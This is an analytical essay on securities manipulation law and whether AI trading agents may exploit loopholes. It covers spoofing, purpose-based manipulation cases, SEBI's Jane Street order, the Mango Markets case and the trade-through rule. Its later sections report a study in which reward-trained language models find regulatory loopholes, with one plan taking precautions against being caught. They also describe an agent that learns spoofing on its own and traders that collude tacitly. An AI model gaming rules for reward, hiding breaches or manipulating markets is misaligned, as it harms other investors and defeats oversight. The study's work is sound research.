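An agent cannot follow Rule 2010 to the letter without some view of what is fair in the trade. Past decisions narrow the question, and FINRA has not used the rule to outlaw latency arbitrage or payment for order flow, which the SEC openly permits. The rule covers only FINRA's members and their staff, so the same agent would have to meet the standard at a brokerage but not at a hedge fund that isn't a member.

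### The main prohibitions

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act is the most direct US ban on manipulating stock prices. It forbids a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". The word "actual" means genuine trades can break the law. Any large purchase tends to raise the price, as the pension fund's purchase of 200,000 shares did, so the trader's purpose separates a crime from ordinary investing.

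The SEC's Rule 10b-5, which applies section 10(b), forbids three things in connection with buying or selling a security: schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements about important facts, and any practice that operates as a fraud on someone. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have intended to deceive, manipulate or defraud, so carelessness is not enough. Most lower courts also accept recklessness.

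Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has expressly banned spoofing in futures markets. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". No similar statute covers stocks, so the SEC brings stock spoofing cases under sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. Cancelling an order is legal and very common. Market makers cancel most of their orders because they have to update their quotes whenever prices move.

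US courts developed most insider trading law from section 10(b), and they treat insider trading as a breach of duty. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a worker at a printing company identified takeover targets from confidential documents and bought their shares. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold the shares. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), it held that a lawyer who traded on a takeover planned by his firm's client could be guilty of fraud because he had deceived the firm and the client. Duty also explains why a broker may not trade ahead of a client's order, while a stranger who guesses that the order is coming may do so.

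European law depends less on duty and intent. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or holds a price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to do either. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader intended this. The trader has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the authorities have accepted. Article 12 explicitly includes algorithmic and high-frequency strategies that mislead others by placing, changing or cancelling orders.

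### Real trades made for a bad reason

A spoofer sends a false signal by posting an order that it doesn't want anyone to accept. The harder case is a trader who actually buys shares at the market price and bears the risk of owning them, but does so only to move the price.

Suppose a trader has sold put options on a million shares. The options let their holders sell the shares to the trader at $20.00, and they expire at today's close. A few minutes before the close, the shares are trading at $19.90, so the trader is about to lose $100,000. The trader quickly buys 50,000 shares at an average of $19.96, and the stock closes at $20.01, so the options expire worthless. The next morning the trader sells the shares at an average of $19.88, losing $4,000 on them but ending up $96,000 better off than if the options had paid out. Every trade was real, and the trader said nothing to anyone.

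In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a federal judge in New York considered a similar allegation about options on a Mexican broadcaster's shares. The judge held that an open-market trade can be manipulation if the trader makes it to affect the price artificially and has no legitimate economic reason for it. The test is whether the trader would have made the trade without that aim, and in the example the trader clearly would not have.

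The D.C. Circuit had taken a similar view in *Markowski v. SEC* (2001). A brokerage had taken a small company public, then supported its share price by bidding high and buying whatever shares others wanted to sell. The brokerage's managers said the bids and trades were genuine. The court upheld the SEC's penalties, reasoning that Congress seemed to have decided that manipulation can be illegal "solely because of the actor's purpose".

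The Third Circuit was more demanding in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, decided the same year. An investment fund had made a loan that it could convert into shares at a discount to the market price, so a lower price would give it more shares. It sold the shares short while the loan was outstanding, and the borrower accused it of manipulation. The court ruled for the fund because short selling is lawful and the borrower had no evidence that the fund had put false information into the market or created a false impression of trading.

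In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the Second Circuit agreed with *Markowski* that a trader's purpose can be enough to make otherwise harmless trades manipulative. Credit Suisse had sold notes that lost value when futures on market volatility rose. Investors alleged that it issued millions more of them, knowing that its own purchases of those futures would one day make the notes collapse. The notes lost more than 90% of their value in one day in February 2018. The court let the case go ahead even though Credit Suisse had an ordinary reason to buy the futures, which was to hedge its risk. It had to assume that the allegations were true and did not decide whether Credit Suisse intended to manipulate the market.

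These courts differ less than they appear to, because a judge looking for false information can find it in a purchase made only to raise the price, which misleads everyone who takes it as a sign of what the shares are worth. But under the Third Circuit's approach, a trader who bought the 50,000 shares would have a serious defence that the D.C. Circuit would probably reject.

Even if a court accepts the theory, prosecutors may find the trader's purpose hard to prove. The government accused John Mulheren, a trader, of buying 75,000 shares of Gulf & Western to push the price up to $45 as a favour to the speculator Ivan Boesky. The Second Circuit reversed his conviction in 1991. The court had misgivings about the theory but accepted it for the sake of argument, and found too little evidence that raising the price had been Mulheren's only aim. A trader with any other plausible reason for buying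 the shares is therefore hard to convict.

### An economic test for manipulation

The economists Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan argue in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (2008) that the law should treat a strategy as illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that makes prices less accurate and also makes the market less liquid. In a less liquid market, other people find it harder to trade at a good price.

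They require both harms because ordinary trading often causes only one. An investor who buys after months of research makes the price more accurate, but also makes market makers wary, which widens the spread. A law that prohibited every trade that hurt liquidity would therefore prohibit trading on such research. Someone who sells a large holding to buy a house may push the price below what the shares are worth, but market makers welcome such customers and can offer everyone a narrower spread because of them.

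| Strategy | Effect on price accuracy | Effect on liquidity | Manipulation under the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying after original research | Better | Worse | No |
| Posting a spoofed order | Worse | Worse | Yes |
| Winning a latency race | Very slightly better | Worse | No |
| Selling alongside a forced seller | Worse | Worse | Yes, if intended |

A spoofed order does both kinds of damage. Suppose a stock is worth $20.01, with a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.02. A trader who wants to buy 200 shares first offers to sell 5,000 at $20.03. The offer signals heavy selling, so other traders' programs lower their quotes by two cents. The spoofer buys 200 shares at $20.00, which saves $4, and cancels the large offer. The price has moved away from the shares' value for no good reason. The 5,000 shares were never for sale, and market makers who have lost money this way will quote more cautiously.

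John Arnold, a former energy trader, argued in a 2015 Bloomberg column that spoofing mainly hurts high-frequency firms that trade ahead of other people's orders. If so, it might help large investors by making that practice less profitable. But a fake order also misleads market makers who use the order book to set fair quotes. The US ban makes no exception for spoofing in self-defence.

A latency race fails only the liquidity half of Kyle and Viswanathan's test. Sniping widens the spread, but the winner also moves the price towards the right level, if only a few microseconds sooner than it would have moved anyway. Manipulation must fail both halves, so the test gives no reason to prosecute the winner, and neither does US law. The test only defines a crime, so an exchange may still have good reasons to prevent the race with a speed bump or batch auctions.

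The test works less well for some practices that critics call predatory but that involve no deception. In the earlier example, another trader sold alongside the distressed hedge fund, which made the price less accurate and the market less liquid just when the fund needed buyers. If the trader intended this, the test suggests the sales were illegal, but *Colkitt* suggests they were legal because they were real sales. The test would also be hard to apply in court, since someone would have to estimate what the price and spread would have been without the suspect trades.

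### Jane Street and the Indian bank index

India's case against Jane Street concerns real trades made on a large scale. On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, issued its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*. According to Kansal's *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (2025), SEBI accused four linked companies of distorting the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on days when options on the index expired.

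SEBI describes the main strategy in three steps:

1. In the morning, Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures, which pushed the index up.
2. While the index was high, it built much larger positions in options that would pay off if the index fell.
3. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures. The index fell and the options gained value.

SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. On those days, Jane Street made 39.1 billion rupees on the options and lost about 2 billion on the shares and futures, according to SteelEye's *Jane Street Fine*. Informist Media's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation* reports that SEBI regarded the losses as the cost of the scheme and did not subtract them when it calculated how much to seize.

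On six days SEBI saw a different pattern, which it calls "extended marking the close." Jane Street already held large option positions and traded heavily in one direction during the last hour to move the closing level that determined the options' payout. The trader in the example based on *Masri* did the same with one stock.

Jane Street said that it was "committed to operating in compliance with all regulations", as Fortune (2025) reported, and told its staff that the trades were basic index arbitrage. An arbitrageur who finds that options imply a lower index level than the shares do will sell the expensive side and buy the cheap one. The trader often loses on one side and gains more on the other, so a loss on the shares doesn't prove manipulation. SEBI's best reply is its finding that Jane Street's option positions were several times larger than its purchases of shares and futures, whereas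 an arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides roughly equal.

SEBI had a cautionary letter sent to the companies in February 2025, and says that they manipulated another index, the Nifty 50, at least three times afterwards. If that is right, it is useful evidence of intent, because a firm that has heard a regulator's objection can no longer say that it never considered how its trading affected the index.

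SEBI barred the companies from trading and ordered them to put 48.4 billion rupees, about $500 million, into an escrow account. They deposited the money, which ended most of the restrictions, including the trading ban, according to SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, where its lawyer argued that the index shares rose or fell regardless of its trading and had sometimes risen while it was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India at the time. It also cites earlier reviews by the stock exchange and SEBI that it says found no evidence of manipulation, as Kochuveedan (2026) reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*.

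The two sides then argued over documents. SEBI had handed over trading records with the other parties' names blacked out, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026), and Jane Street asked for more. The tribunal reserved its decision on that request on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI's order is still interim, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the trading was manipulation.

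### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg defended his cryptocurrency scheme on Mango Markets by saying that the software allowed it. Mango Markets was a trading platform run by programs on a blockchain. Users could borrow cryptocurrency from it against their other holdings, which the platform valued automatically using market prices.

In October 2022 Eisenberg used two accounts to trade with himself on Mango, so that one of them held a very large bet that the platform's token, MNGO, would rise. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, where few people traded it, and the price rose more than tenfold. The bet now appeared very valuable, so he was able to borrow about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against it, which he withdrew. The price of MNGO soon collapsed, leaving almost no collateral for the loan. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", according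 to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

A jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which left the government free to consider retrying him, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no proof that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. The platform had no terms of service, the judge saw no evidence that pressing "borrow" involved a promise to repay, and the software had measured the collateral's price itself.

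Prosecutors appealed, and in a filing of 22 December 2025 they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also said that Mango's software was no different in principle from a program a bank uses to approve loans. The appeal appears to be undecided.

Lawyers for the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who were later acquitted over their trap for sandwich bots, relied in court on Eisenberg's win, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. But the win does not establish that a trader may do whatever a platform's code allows. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Judge Subramanian considered Mango's design only when judging what happened on Mango. He assessed the purchases that drove up MNGO elsewhere by their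 effect on the wider market, because they affected people who had never used Mango.

### Proving what an AI agent intended

Prosecutors in manipulation cases usually rely on evidence from people to show what a trading program was meant to do. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld the first criminal conviction under the spoofing ban. Michael Coscia had hired a programmer to write software that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The programmer testified that the large orders were meant as decoys and that the software was designed to keep them from trading. On one exchange, more than a third of the small orders traded, but fewer than one in a thousand of the large ones did.

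With an AI agent, there might be no such witness. Suppose a firm trains an agent to maximise profit in a simulated market and never mentions spoofing. The agent learns by trial and error that offering to sell 5,000 shares and cancelling a moment later lowers the price at which it can buy, then does this on a real exchange. Its orders and cancellations are identical to a spoofer's, and so is the harm to other traders. But the firm's staff did not design this tactic and may not know the agent uses it. Prosecutors might be unable to show that anyone in this case intended anything illegal, though a human trader who placed the same orders while planning to cancel them would be committing a crime.

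The agent itself could reasonably be said to intend to cancel. If it withdraws the offer every time someone comes close to accepting it, and earns money only because it does, its behaviour is structured like a plan. But current US law imposes duties on people and companies, not on software. *Law-Following AI* proposes to change this by treating AI agents as "legal actors", which would have legal duties but no rights. Courts would still have to decide what counts as a purpose in a machine. An agent built on a language model may write out its reasons before it trades, and courts could read them, but a written reason isn't always the real cause of an action.

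The firm could still be liable. If its monitoring system flagged the pattern and managers ignored the alert, a court could find them reckless, which is often enough for liability under Rule 10b-5. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers that connect to exchanges to keep controls on the orders they send, regardless of intent. FINRA also bans its members from frequently posting several orders on one side of the market, trading on the other side once prices react, and then cancelling the original orders, and the ban does not mention intent. In Europe, liability under Article 12 would depend on whether the orders were likely to mislead other traders, and the agent's training would be no excuse.

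The gap in the law is therefore widest for US criminal charges and for strategies that regulators have not yet described. A new kind of open-market manipulation would fall into this gap because it may differ from ordinary trading only in purpose. Experiments have shown that AI traders can find harmful strategies that nobody taught them.

Before placing an order, an agent needs some account of its own purpose to decide whether section 9(a)(2) allows it, even if prosecutors couldn't prove that purpose. Software could try to answer the question from *Masri*, which is whether the order would still be worth placing if it had no effect on the price or on what other traders believe. Neither the purchase of 50,000 shares before the close nor the decoy offer of 5,000 would be worthwhile without that effect. The sniper's purchase would be, because it makes money from a price that was already wrong.

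## What securities rules are meant to protect, and whether these practices defeat it

A sniper doesn't need to mislead anyone, so its purchase isn't manipulation. Critics can still object that the purchase defeats the purpose of securities rules. Judging that objection requires knowing whom a rule protects and from what. Courts have long asked this in tort cases to help decide whether someone who broke a statute must compensate a person who was hurt.

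### A test from tort law

In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens required by an order under a British statute on animal diseases, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Their owners sued, arguing that pens would have kept the sheep on the ship. The court assumed this was true but ruled against them because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading, and these sheep had drowned. The owners would have had a much stronger case if the sheep had arrived ill.

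Section 286 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, sets out a more detailed version. A court may use a statute as the standard of reasonable conduct if the statute's purpose, at least in part, is to protect:

- a group of people that includes the victim
- the particular interest that suffered
- that interest against the kind of harm that resulted
- that interest against the particular hazard that caused the harm

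The sheep's owners would probably pass the first two parts, since the order protected people with livestock and the sheep were their property. They would fail the other two, because the sheep died by drowning rather than from disease, and the cause was a rough sea rather than a source of infection. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code works in a similar way. It makes people liable for culpably breaking a law meant to protect someone else, and German courts ask whether the victim and the harm fall within that protection.

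In all these versions the defendant has already broken a rule, and the test limits the consequences. Suppose the order had covered only sheep, and a shipowner carried goats without pens. Goats spread disease too, so the shipowner would have defeated the order's purpose without breaking the order. Nothing in *Gorris* creates a duty to pen goats. Parliament might have forgotten about them, or it might have decided pens for them cost too much. Anyone who thinks the shipowner should have used pens anyway needs a separate argument.

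Latency arbitrage, order anticipation and payment for order flow are mostly like the goats. The test can show whether a practice is a loophole, based on whether it harms the people a rule protects in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Whether an AI agent should avoid using a loophole is a separate question.

### The stated aims of US securities law

The Securities Exchange Act tells the SEC to protect investors and maintain fair and orderly markets. Since 1996 it has also told the agency to consider whether a new rule will promote efficiency, competition and capital formation, which means companies' ability to raise money. Section 11A, which Congress added in 1975, is more specific. As the SEC summarises it, the section calls for a national market system with five features:

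- economically efficient execution of trades
- fair competition among brokers and among markets
- transparent prices
- best execution of investors' orders
- a chance for investors' orders to meet without a dealer, where this is consistent with efficiency and best execution

These aims often conflict. Suppose one retail customer wants to buy 100 shares and another wants to sell 100, when the best public prices are $20.00 and $20.04. A wholesaler might sell to the first at $20.03 and buy from the second at $20.01. Both customers get a better price than the public one, and the wholesaler makes $2. If the two orders had met directly at $20.02, each customer would have been a dollar better off. But the orders would have had to be in the same place at the same time, and a customer who waits for a matching order may miss the trade. Congress left the SEC to decide how much waiting is worthwhile.

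Protecting one group of investors can also hurt another. The SEC thinks today's emphasis on price and speed may help retail orders but make large institutional orders more expensive. "Competition" can mean exchanges competing for business or orders competing to offer the best price. Opening more exchanges increases competition between exchanges but can weaken competition between orders by scattering them. When the SEC adopted Regulation NMS in 2005, it wanted to avoid both isolated markets and a single centralised one.

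Almost any trading practice serves at least one aim as broad as efficiency or investor protection. A sniper can defend a trade on efficiency grounds even if the pension fund that sold to it objects, citing investor protection. The tort test gives clearer answers when applied to individual rules, which protect particular people from particular harms.

### The trade-through rule and the speed race

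Regulators now disagree about whether the trade-through rule did more to serve its purpose or to defeat it. The SEC adopted the rule in 2005, calling it the "order protection rule", to encourage investors to post public limit orders by making it harder for others to trade past those orders at a worse price. The SEC also wanted to protect people who send market orders. In 2003, when dealers filled small investors' orders themselves, nearly one in 30 of those trades seems to have been at a worse price than one readily available elsewhere.

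Two commissioners, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, dissented. Atkins now chairs the SEC and has called the rule "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*.

The SEC now believes that the rule has contributed to the race for speed. Its explanation has several steps:

1. A new exchange opens and sometimes posts the best price in a stock. Other venues generally may not trade past that price, so brokers need a way to reach the exchange, however little business it does.
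2. Brokers pay for its data and connections, which helps keep small exchanges open. Ten of the 17 exchanges each handle less than 1% of trading.
3. Offers to trade the same stock are spread over more order books. The exchanges' computers sit in three data centres in New Jersey, and signals take roughly 143 to 304 microseconds to travel between them by fibre.
4. When the price changes on one exchange, quotes on the others can be out of date for about that long, and fast firms race to reach them.

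The SEC estimates that a broker connected to every exchange spends about $5.7 million a year on data and connections. The broker may pass some of that cost on to investors.

The rule can also expose large orders. Suppose a broker wants 10,000 shares for a pension fund. Three exchanges each offer 500 shares at $50.00, and a fourth offers 10,000 at $50.01. Without the rule, the broker could buy everything on the fourth exchange for $500,100. With the rule, it has to buy 1,500 of the 10,000 shares on the three cheaper exchanges. An exception lets it send all four orders at once. If they arrive together, the fund pays $500,085 and saves $15. But if the seller on the fourth exchange notices the other purchases in time and raises its price to $50.03, the fund pays $500,255, which is $155 more than without the rule.

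It is doubtful that the rule still does much good. Commission staff compared regular trading hours with the early and late sessions, when the rule does not apply. During regular hours, about 0.3% of trades in company shares were made at a worse price than was available elsewhere, compared with 0.5% before the market opened and 0.4% after it closed. The difference is small, but that may be partly because some firms follow the rule all day, as a Citadel representative told the SEC that Citadel does. Traders also often post small orders that the rule doesn't protect, so protection may not be why they display orders.

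Retail customers may still need the rule in some cases. When a small, unprotected offer in an expensive stock has a better price, wholesalers fill the customer's order at a worse price about 15% to 18% of the time. The SEC found that this happens less often as trades get larger, so the figure probably overstates how often bigger orders would get worse prices if the rule disappeared.

The trade-through rule may plausibly contribute to speed races, but it can't be their main cause. About half of the ten exchanges that have opened since 2005 were already running as private trading venues when the SEC adopted the rule. Exchanges also earn a share of the revenue from the consolidated feed, which made up almost 60% of one small exchange's income in 2024. Aquilina and colleagues found frequent races on a single exchange in London, although Britain has no trade-through rule. Abolishing the rule might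 reduce the number of places where a quote can go stale, but exchanges would still process messages one at a time.

The savings are uncertain too. The SEC estimates that the whole industry would save about $12 million a year on compliance procedures, so most of the benefit would have to come from simpler systems and better prices on large orders. The Citadel representative estimated that small stock and options exchanges cost the industry about $375 million a year, but did not expect abolition to lower that cost by much. Firms have already connected to those exchanges, and their duty of best execution makes it hard to disconnect.

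The public comment period ended on 17 August 2026. Exchanges and trade associations were then debating how the SEC should structure the repeal of the trade-through rule, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Rescind Trade-Through Rule Garners Strong Response From Exchanges* (2026). In September, *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO* (Basar, 2026) reported calls for the agency not to weaken the national best bid and offer, the benchmark for price improvement. In October, a top SEC official said the rule would probably end in the first quarter of 2027, according to the investor newsletter article *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). The agency also plans to revise its rules on exchange fees and the smallest permitted price steps.

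The SEC adopted the rule to serve the aims Congress listed in section 11A, and now proposes to abolish it for the same purpose. Markets have become faster and a different majority runs the agency, but the aims haven't changed, so someone who read only those aims couldn't tell which decision was right.

### Applying the test to the three practices

The table compares each practice with the existing rule that comes closest to covering it.

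| Practice | Whom the rule protects | From what | Does the practice defeat this purpose? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency arbitrage | People who post or accept public quotes (trade-through rule) | Trades that bypass the best price | Only indirectly, by making it costlier to post quotes | Low |
| Order anticipation from public data | Clients who give a broker a large order (front-running rule) | Misuse of confidential information | No | Fairly high |
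| Payment for order flow | Brokers' customers (best execution) | Worse prices than the broker could reasonably get | Yes, if the broker gives up better prices to get paid | High for deals like Robinhood's, low for the practice in general |

A sniper takes the best available price, so it doesn't bypass anyone. But the SEC wanted to encourage people to post orders in public, and sniping penalizes those who do. The pension fund lost $9 only because it had posted an offer. In the terms of section 286, the fund is in the group the trade-through rule protects, but its loss came from a different hazard. The rule protects offers from being ignored, and the sniper accepted the fund's offer. The case against sniping therefore rests mainly on the broad aim of investor protection, which has to be weighed against the other aims.

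In order anticipation, a stranger who spots the pension fund's buying can cost it as much as a dishonest broker could. This defeats the purpose of the front-running rule if the rule exists to stop people from trading ahead of large orders, but not if it exists to stop brokers from betraying their clients. The second, narrower purpose fits the text better, because the rule applies only to brokerage firms and their staff, and only when the information isn't public.

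The test inherently depends on how broadly a rule's purpose is described. The sheep's owners could have won if the court had described the purpose of the pens as keeping livestock safe at sea. A trader who wants to make a trade will be tempted to describe the purpose narrowly, and a critic to describe it broadly. The wording and history of a rule limit the choice but don't always settle it.

Payment for order flow comes closest to defeating a rule's purpose. The duty of best execution exists because customers rely on brokers to look for good prices. Robinhood accepted worse prices for its customers in exchange for higher payments to itself, which would have worked against that purpose even if it had fully disclosed the deal. It is much less clear whether payment for order flow defeats the purpose at an ordinary broker, since Schwarz and colleagues found that payments explained little of the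 difference in prices between brokers.

Some exchanges pay rebates, which create a similar conflict of interest. The SEC points out that these may tempt a broker to send orders wherever the rebate is highest. If payment for order flow is a loophole in best execution, exchange rebates may be one too.

### Gaps that regulators know about

Regulators have studied all three practices and left them largely legal. The SEC asked about order anticipation in 2010 but did not ban it, and in 2025 it withdrew a proposal for stricter duties on brokers that take payment for order flow. In a 2026 proposal, the SEC said latency arbitrage may raise other traders' costs. The proposal would remove a rule that helps create opportunities for latency arbitrage, but it would not stop traders from using those that remain.

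The SEC can also adjust a rule when its wording gets in the way of its purpose. The trade-through rule protects a quote only if it is immediately available. In 2005 the agency said that "immediate" ruled out any intentional delay. In 2016, the year IEX opened as an exchange with its 350-microsecond delay, the SEC decided that a quote could be delayed and still count as "immediate" if the delay was too short to frustrate the rule's purposes. That decision helped market makers avoid sniping but did not prohibit it.

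If regulators have heard complaints about a lawful practice, looked at the evidence and decided not to act, a trader has some reason to think the practice is acceptable, or at least that a ban would do more harm than good. A trader who discovers a completely new strategy has no such reason, because regulators and lawmakers have not considered it.

The US Supreme Court has treated legislative inaction similarly. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), it gave little weight to Congress's failure to pass a bill, because legislators may reject a bill for many reasons. But in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), it gave real weight to inaction. The tax authorities had decided that racially discriminatory private schools could not be tax-exempt charities. Congress knew about the policy and held hearings on it, but none of the 13 bills introduced to overturn it got out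 of committee.

A regulator may knowingly tolerate a harmful practice because it lacks the legal power to act, fears a lawsuit or has given in to lobbying. Citadel has already sued the SEC twice over protections against sniping. The SEC made its proposal on brokers' duties under one set of commissioners and withdrew it under another. British and EU lawmakers looked at the same conflict of interest and banned the payments. American tolerance of the payments is therefore good evidence that brokers may legally accept them, but much weaker evidence that they are harmless.

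Regulators' tolerance also covers only the practice they examined. The SEC knows that firms race to trade against stale quotes. An AI agent could not rely on that tolerance if it learned to make quotes go stale, for example by flooding an exchange with messages to slow other traders' cancellations.

### Harm spread over many people

*Gorris* involved identifiable owners who had lost particular sheep, whereas latency arbitrage spreads small losses across many investors. Few people would notice losing half a tick per share and nobody would sue over it, but estimates of the worldwide total run to billions of dollars a year.

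A test based on individual victims works poorly here. Most of the investors who pay don't trade with a sniper themselves, so they can't identify the trade that hurt them. A class action can combine small losses, but the investors must still trace those losses to the defendant's conduct. The pension funds that sued the exchanges over faster access failed to do so.

In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that investors could not claim compensation under section 823(2) of the Civil Code for a breach of the ban on market manipulation then in force. It held that the ban protected the working of the market as a whole, and that any benefit to individual investors was only a side effect. A practice that slightly damages the whole market, even an illegal one, can therefore fall outside a test that requires a particular victim.

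A regulator can avoid this problem. The SEC, for example, can penalise a manipulator without proving that any particular investor lost money. An AI agent, or the firm that runs it, could also assess the harm from all the agent's trades together instead of asking whether each one does noticeable harm.

The difference is large because a few firms collect most of the gains from scattered losers. In the London data, six firms won more than 80% of the races, or roughly 70 wins a day for each firm in each of the 100 largest stocks. At an average of £2 a race, a typical firm in this group would make about £14,000 a day, or £3.5 million a year. A single £2 trade doesn't look like an injury to anyone, but the firm can't call a year's total trivial.

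Small benefits have to be added up in the same way. Canada's message fees, for instance, discouraged high-frequency trading and so made small trades more expensive. If fast firms save millions of investors a few pence each, those savings have to be weighed against the cost of the races. The question is then whether a practice costs investors more than it saves them, rather than whether a trade wronged somebody.

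## How AI systems behave when rewarded for lawful profit

Regulators can weigh the harms and benefits of a trading practice only after someone has noticed it. An AI system searching for profit might find lawful ways to take money from others that nobody has examined yet. Most experiments on this use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Systems trained this way sometimes score well without doing what their designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens when the reward comes from doing well under a set of regulations.

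### Training a model inside a set of rules

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two come from real regulations that people exploited until the authorities amended them to close the loopholes. The researchers removed those amendments, which they call patches, and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the invented ones in fictional worlds.

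A round of training has five steps:

1. A language model reads the regulation, the scoring system and any patches added so far, and writes several plans for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model works out what actions each plan involves, applies a fixed description of their consequences, and scores the result.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns *η* + *q*, where *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to its rank among the plans in its group, and *η* is 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't.
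4. Training adjusts the first model so that it writes more plans like the ones that earned most.
5. The system turns each successful loophole into a new patch and adds it to the rules for the next round.

This reward does not depend on a regulation's purpose. The set-up is therefore close to telling a trading agent to make as much money as it can within the rules, except that breaking the original rules loses points only if the simulated institution reacts. One published plan includes precautions against being caught breaching a company's terms, which is the behaviour of an AI henchman rather than a law-following agent.

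### What the model found

After training, the model had rediscovered 61.25% of the patched loopholes in the real regulations (its recall). Of the loopholes it proposed, 90.85% matched a patch in the answer key (its precision). The table compares these results with three methods that produced the same number of plans without training the model.

| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, invented regulations | Recall, fictional worlds |
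|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Many plans from the untrained model | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with new patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

The untrained model already found more than half of the real loopholes, and training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional worlds, training did worse than asking the untrained model for more plans. The model seems to have much of this ability before training, and a firm could bring it out by repeatedly asking for profitable plans.

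The model may also have remembered some of the real loopholes, since news reports and policy documents describe them. But it found about half of the planted ones too, which it couldn't have remembered. A model trained only on the real regulations also scored over 15 points higher on the planted loopholes than models trained on those directly, which suggests it had learned something general.

Liu and colleagues repeated the training on four other openly available models, which rediscovered 46% to 52% of the real loopholes. They did not test the leading commercial models, which are far more capable but have also had more safety training, so their results could be higher or lower. In three environments used to test defences, the model recovered 90% of the patches to bankruptcy rules and 80% of those to tax rules, but only 40% of those to securities rules. One environment is weak evidence about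 securities law in general, but the low result is a reason not to apply the 61% figure to trading.

### Patches, penalties and self-criticism

In five of the real environments, the researchers ran 100 rounds instead of the usual ten. The model kept finding new loopholes throughout, ending with 12 to 65 distinct ones per environment. Later plans often relied on the same mechanism as earlier ones but matched the wording of the patches more closely. Patching still had an effect, as scores mostly peaked early and, in four of the five environments, no plan in the last round got past all the accumulated patches.

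When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many as before. Presumably, a plan that stays within the wording of the rules rarely triggers a penalty. Larger fines might stop an AI agent willing to break the law from manipulating prices, but they would not discourage it from using a lawful loophole.

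The model was also poor at judging whether the loopholes it had found were exploitative. When asked, it flagged only 37% of them on average. It did well on plans with obvious legal or ethical issues, but badly when the problem lay in an ambiguous procedure or in how two institutions interact. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked for a high-scoring plan. A firm that relied on its trading agent to report dubious strategies would therefore probably miss many of them, though a separate, more capable reviewer might catch more.

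The study used simulated institutions, and the same commercial language model ran the simulation and judged whether a loophole matched a patch. Its matching seems reliable, since it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample pairs. The simplified institutions are a bigger weakness. The simulated regulator could respond to a loophole only by adding another written rule, while a real one can use open standards such as FINRA's "just and equitable principles of trade", or ask a court to consider a trader's purpose, as the SEC did in *Masri*. The study is good evidence that rewarding a model for results under written rules leads it to find loopholes, but it can't show how many of them would still work in a real market.

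### Traders that learn to hold back

Several AI traders can also end up taking more from other investors than any of them could in competition, just by adapting to each other. Suppose two trading firms both know that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $11.20. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both firms pay the final price.

| | Each firm buys | Price rises by | Each firm earns |
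|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 shares | 80 cents | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 shares | 60 cents | $1,800 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3,000 and 4,500 shares | 75 cents | $1,350 and $2,025 |

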